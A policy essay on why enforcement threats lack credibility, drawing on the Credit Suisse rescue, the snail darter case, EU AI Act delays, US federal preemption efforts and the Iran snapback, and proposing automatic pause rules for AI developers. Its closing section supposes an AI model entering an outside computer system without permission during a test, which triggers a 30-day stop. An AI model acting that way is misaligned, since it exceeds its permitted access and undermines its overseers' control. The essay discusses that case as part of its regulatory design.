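After the 2008 financial crisis, Switzerland required its largest banks to prepare for their own failure. If Credit Suisse collapsed, the regulator, FINMA, could cancel its existing shares and turn tens of billions of francs of its bonds into new shares. Investors would then bear the losses, and the bank could stay open without a public rescue.

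Customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs from Credit Suisse in late 2022, and the withdrawals accelerated in March 2023. FINMA had the plan ready, but over the weekend of March 18 and 19 the Swiss government instead used emergency powers to arrange a sale to UBS, Switzerland's other global bank, for 3 billion francs. The government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses and up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans.

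Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, argued that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis, and that it was no time for experiments. Several American banks had just failed, and no country had ever put such a large global bank through this process. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, later concluded that the Swiss plan was a workable alternative. But the Board had some interest in saying so because it had helped design the process, and no one can test whether the plan would have worked that weekend.

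The rescue cost taxpayers nothing in the end, because UBS gave up the guarantees that August without using them. But Switzerland now has one global bank instead of two, and UBS's assets are well above the country's yearly economic output. UBS's lenders know that the government will find it even harder to let this bank fail.

### A dam and a three-inch fish

Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, federal agencies must ensure that their projects do not threaten the survival of a protected species. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was already building the Tellico Dam when a zoologist discovered a small fish, the snail darter, in the river the dam would flood. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975. The law student Hiram Hill and others sued the next year under a clause that lets any citizen enforce the act.

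In June 1978, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *TVA v. Hill* that the government had to stop building a nearly finished dam to protect an endangered fish, though it had already spent more than $100 million on the project. The Court found that Congress had meant to prevent extinctions "whatever the cost", and that judges could not weigh the fish's survival against the money spent.

Supporters of the Tellico Dam argued that Congress had never imagined the Endangered Species Act stopping an almost completed project, and had kept funding the dam after the snail darter, a small fish, was listed as endangered. Congress responded by creating a committee of senior officials who could exempt a project if its benefits clearly outweighed those of the alternatives. In January 1979, the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, after its economists had concluded that the dam was not worth even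 the cost of finishing it.

Congress then exempted the dam through a clause in a spending bill. A Tennessee representative added the clause in less than a minute, and no one read it aloud. President Carter signed the bill that September, and the reservoir began to fill in November. The snail darter survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers, and they later found more elsewhere.

One advantage of openly overriding the Endangered Species Act, rather than quietly neglecting it, was that it still bound everyone else. Officials at the Tennessee Valley Authority could not ignore their duty under the Act, because citizens could sue them. Legislators had to vote to change the law, although most may not have noticed what they were voting for.

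### Europe postpones part of its AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law adopted on July 8, delayed them to December 2, 2027, and delayed the rules for AI in certain regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the change appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

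The practical reason lawmakers gave for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise compliance. Holding companies to an unfinished standard would be unfair and expensive. But the national governments that approved the delay were also responsible for setting up those authorities. Officials can therefore create a good reason to postpone a rule by being slow to prepare for it.

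The postponement will exempt some systems for much longer than 16 months. If a developer has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can generally keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite criticism, that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the EU's delay has mostly postponed this problem without fixing it. If she is right, companies will make the same complaints in 2027 and have reason to hope for another delay.

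The EU still made the duties of general-purpose model developers, including OpenAI, enforceable on August 2 as planned. Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which applies from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. These images were already causing obvious harm. Legislators seem to find it easier to strengthen rules against visible harms than to keep to a timetable for less visible ones.

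### Washington tries to displace state laws

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws without a new federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. An executive order of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

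EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. No court appears to have settled the question, but a lawsuit can pressure a state before any ruling. Colorado had already postponed its 2024 AI Act once before xAI and the Justice Department challenged it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements.

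Minnesota has so far kept its ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. xAI challenged the ban in court in July on free speech grounds, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, a judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed, so the courts may still strike the law down.

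Congress could displace state laws much more securely. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

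The sponsors' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 covers largely the same areas, as would California's proposed AB 1. But the FRONTIER Act would preserve laws that apply to everyone, so a suit like California's against OpenAI could probably continue. On November 19, one sponsor, Lori Trahan, called for letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

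As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, and SB 53 remains in force. Democrats will control the House from January. A single national rule could be an improvement if federal officials enforced it, since developers would have one set of duties and states could not compete by weakening their own rules. If Congress displaced state laws without replacing them, there would be nothing to enforce.

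### The federal alternative

The federal government has instead relied on the White House accord of September 29, 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a stopgap while the president opposes legislation and Congress cannot agree. Trump suggested that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused AI, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over broken safety claims.

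The companies helped write their own terms, and Basu summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* relays a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated an early version of the terms before the White House meeting. An OpenAI executive said afterward that developers would have to make the commitments more specific.

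The accord contained no threat, so federal officials had none to back down from, unlike the EU's finance ministers. They kept full discretion over what to do after a breach, which leaves them free to respond to events but gives a developer little idea of what would happen if it broke its word. The government could still act under existing laws. In early October, news reports suggested that the Federal Trade Commission was about to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. By early December, officials had announced no way to enforce the accord itself.

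### Iran and the reversed vote

Governments can make a penalty more believable by having it take effect unless a vote stops it. The United Nations used this method in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran got relief from UN sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear program, but any participant in the deal could start a process, known as snapback, to restore the sanctions.

Normally, a new sanctions resolution needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have blocked one. Under snapback, the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution. If no member proposed it, the Council's president had to, so nobody could halt the 30-day countdown by refusing to hold a vote.

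| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The Security Council approves the deal, with snapback available until October 18, 2025 |
| July 2019 | Iran begins to exceed the deal's limits on enriched uranium |
| August 28, 2025 | Britain, France and Germany start the 30-day process |
| September 19 | A resolution to keep sanctions lifted gets four votes |
| September 26 | A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also gets four votes |
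| September 27 | The sanctions return at 8 p.m. in New York |

The automatic part took 30 days, as planned, but the response lag was more than six years, measured from Iran's first breach of the enrichment limits. European governments had hoped to revive the deal through talks and feared that Iran would expel inspectors if they restored sanctions. Iran argued that the United States had broken the deal first by withdrawing in 2018. The approaching expiry date probably did more to end the delay than Iran's latest breach, because the Europeans would lose the power to restore sanctions if they did not use it by then.

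Iran, Russia and China still reject the restored sanctions, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own obligations and skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure. The EU restored its own sanctions within two days, but by the end of 2025 the Security Council had not revived the committee and expert panel that used to monitor the UN measures. Because the vote was reversed, Russia and China could not block the decision, but they could still refuse to carry it out.

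An earlier attempt went much worse, when the United States tried to start snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members said it no longer had the right, and almost every country ignored the sanctions it declared. A rule with a reversed default needs to state clearly who can start the process.

The EU tried something similar after its failure in 2003. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission proposes against a euro country for its deficit takes effect unless a large majority of ministers rejects it. In 2016, Spain and Portugal met the conditions for a fine. The Commission recommended a fine of zero, citing their difficult economies and their promises to improve, and the ministers accepted. The reform had made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission could still choose not to propose one.

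Both cases suggest that the clock in an AI law should start without a decision by any official. It could start, for example, when a developer files an incident report or on the date the report was due.

### Moving the decision, or making it cheaper

Governments can also give the decision to an agency whose officials don't stand for election. Many have done this with interest rates, because politicians are tempted to promise low inflation and then allow more of it before an election. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no obvious loss of growth. Independence may not be the only cause, since countries whose voters dislike inflation may also be more willing to create such banks.

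A regulator's independence has limits in a crisis. FINMA was independent and had a plan for Credit Suisse, but the alternative required public money, which brought the government into the decision. Politicians can also take that independence away. In March 2025, President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent of the president. An AI regulator would need a secure budget and technical staff as well as legal protection from dismissal.

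Governments find it harder to get around a rule when citizens can go to court over it. The plaintiffs in *TVA v. Hill* (1978) won because the Endangered Species Act imposed a firm duty and let citizens enforce it. Without a duty like that, American courts are usually reluctant to order an agency to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's refusal to enforce a law, unless Congress has limited the agency's discretion.

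Citizen suits are also less suited to preventing a disaster than to stopping a dam, because federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers doubt that people can easily sue over an AI catastrophe before it happens. A narrower duty would be easier to enforce because a court would not have to decide whether the developer was dangerous. SB 53 could require the attorney general to answer any well-documented complaint within 60 days, and let the person who filed it ask a court to order an answer.

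The EU has adopted a rule that stops its own AI enforcer from ignoring requests to act. Under the *Digital Omnibus*, when national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, the office has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't.

Setting money aside in advance can help when officials do not enforce a rule because they cannot afford to. A lack of money was part of the problem in the savings and loan crisis. In 1983, paying off the depositors of the insolvent institutions would have cost an estimated $25 billion, but their insurance fund had only about $6 billion. Taxpayers eventually paid about $124 billion. With a larger fund, officials would still have faced political pressure, but they could not have cited a lack of money as a reason for not acting.

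For AI, the equivalent is paying for backups before anyone needs them. In the shutdown example, the developer had no reason to believe the threat because a shutdown would cause $8 billion of damage to prevent $5 billion of harm. If hospitals and other essential users had a tested way to switch to another developer's model, the damage might fall to $4 billion. The government would then gain $1 billion by carrying out the threat, so the developer would have reason to believe it.

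Officials would have to rehearse the switch to know whether it works. The Swiss had a detailed plan but had never used it to close a global bank, and their fear of experimenting was reasonable. A rehearsal for AI could take one model offline at a few volunteer hospitals for an hour, then for a day. Officials would probably find that some users depend on the model in ways nobody had recorded. The rehearsal would also show the developer that the government was prepared to act.

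### When discretion is better

Automatic rules can do serious harm because the people who write them cannot foresee every situation. An AI model that meets a shutdown trigger might be helping hospitals diagnose patients, or finding software flaws that attackers are trying to exploit. An automatic rule would shut the model down even though an official who could see this would keep it running.

In 2011, the US Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts that were meant to be so unpleasant that both parties would agree on something better. They failed to agree, and about $85 billion of cuts began in March 2013. When unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights that April, Congress let the aviation agency end the leave within a week. Head Start, a preschool program for poor children, lost about 57,000 places that year. The cuts therefore did harm that few people wanted, and Congress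 acted fastest to help air travelers, a group that includes its own members.

The shutdown example can show how much error an automatic rule can tolerate. Suppose the threat works and the developer installs the safeguard, which gains the public $5 billion. But there is a probability *e* that the trigger is met by mistake, causing a pointless shutdown that costs *D*. The automatic rule is better than an empty threat if

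$5 billion > *e* × *D*

If a mistaken shutdown costs $8 billion, the rule is worthwhile for *e* up to 62 percent. If the model has become so essential that a mistake costs $80 billion, the limit falls to about 6 percent. Legislators writing a rule years in advance may have little idea which cost will be closer to the truth.

Kydland and Prescott did not accept ignorance as a general argument for discretion. Their result against discretion holds even when officials know exactly what their policies will do, and they thought frequent intervention was also dangerous when officials know less. This is a fair reply about interest rates, where a mistaken rule usually does gradual damage, but it is weaker for switching off a widely used AI system, where one mistake could do great damage in a day. They also made an exception, suggesting that rules should be slow to change "in all but emergency situations".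 The first severe AI incident would almost certainly qualify as an emergency, and the officials who wanted to avoid applying the rule would probably be the ones declaring the emergency.

### Acting first and reviewing soon

The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set different responses to different circumstances in advance. Legislators can therefore make a mild response automatic and leave a drastic one to people who have seen the evidence.

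Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically. American exchanges stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent before 3:25 p.m., and again if it falls 13 percent. They close for the day only if it falls 20 percent. The 7 percent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. An unnecessary 15-minute halt does little harm, so the exchanges can make it automatic.

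Courts use a similar approach. A federal judge can issue an emergency order before hearing from the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. The deadline limits the harm from a mistaken order and forces someone to look at the evidence quickly.

Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before new monetary and tax rules take effect. Two years is too long for AI, which changes quickly, but delaying changes to a safety rule by even six months would stop legislators from weakening it for the sake of one particular model. As with company frameworks, the delay should apply only to changes that weaken a rule.

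An AI law could combine several of these features. If a model entered an outside computer system without permission during a test or training run, its developer would have to stop that test or run for 30 days. An independent panel could lift the stop early, but only by a public vote with written reasons. Extending the stop beyond 30 days would also require a vote, so a mistaken trigger could not halt the work indefinitely. The developer's released products would stay available during the stop, and withdrawing one would always require a separate decision.

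Developers could tolerate the automatic pause, since OpenAI chose to stop some of its own training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The panel might still be too lenient once the 30 days were over. Until then, delay would hurt the developer, which holds the evidence, just as it hurt the jurisdictions whose literacy tests the Voting Rights Act suspended. A developer that wanted to restart its training run early would have a good reason to hand over its logs in the first week.
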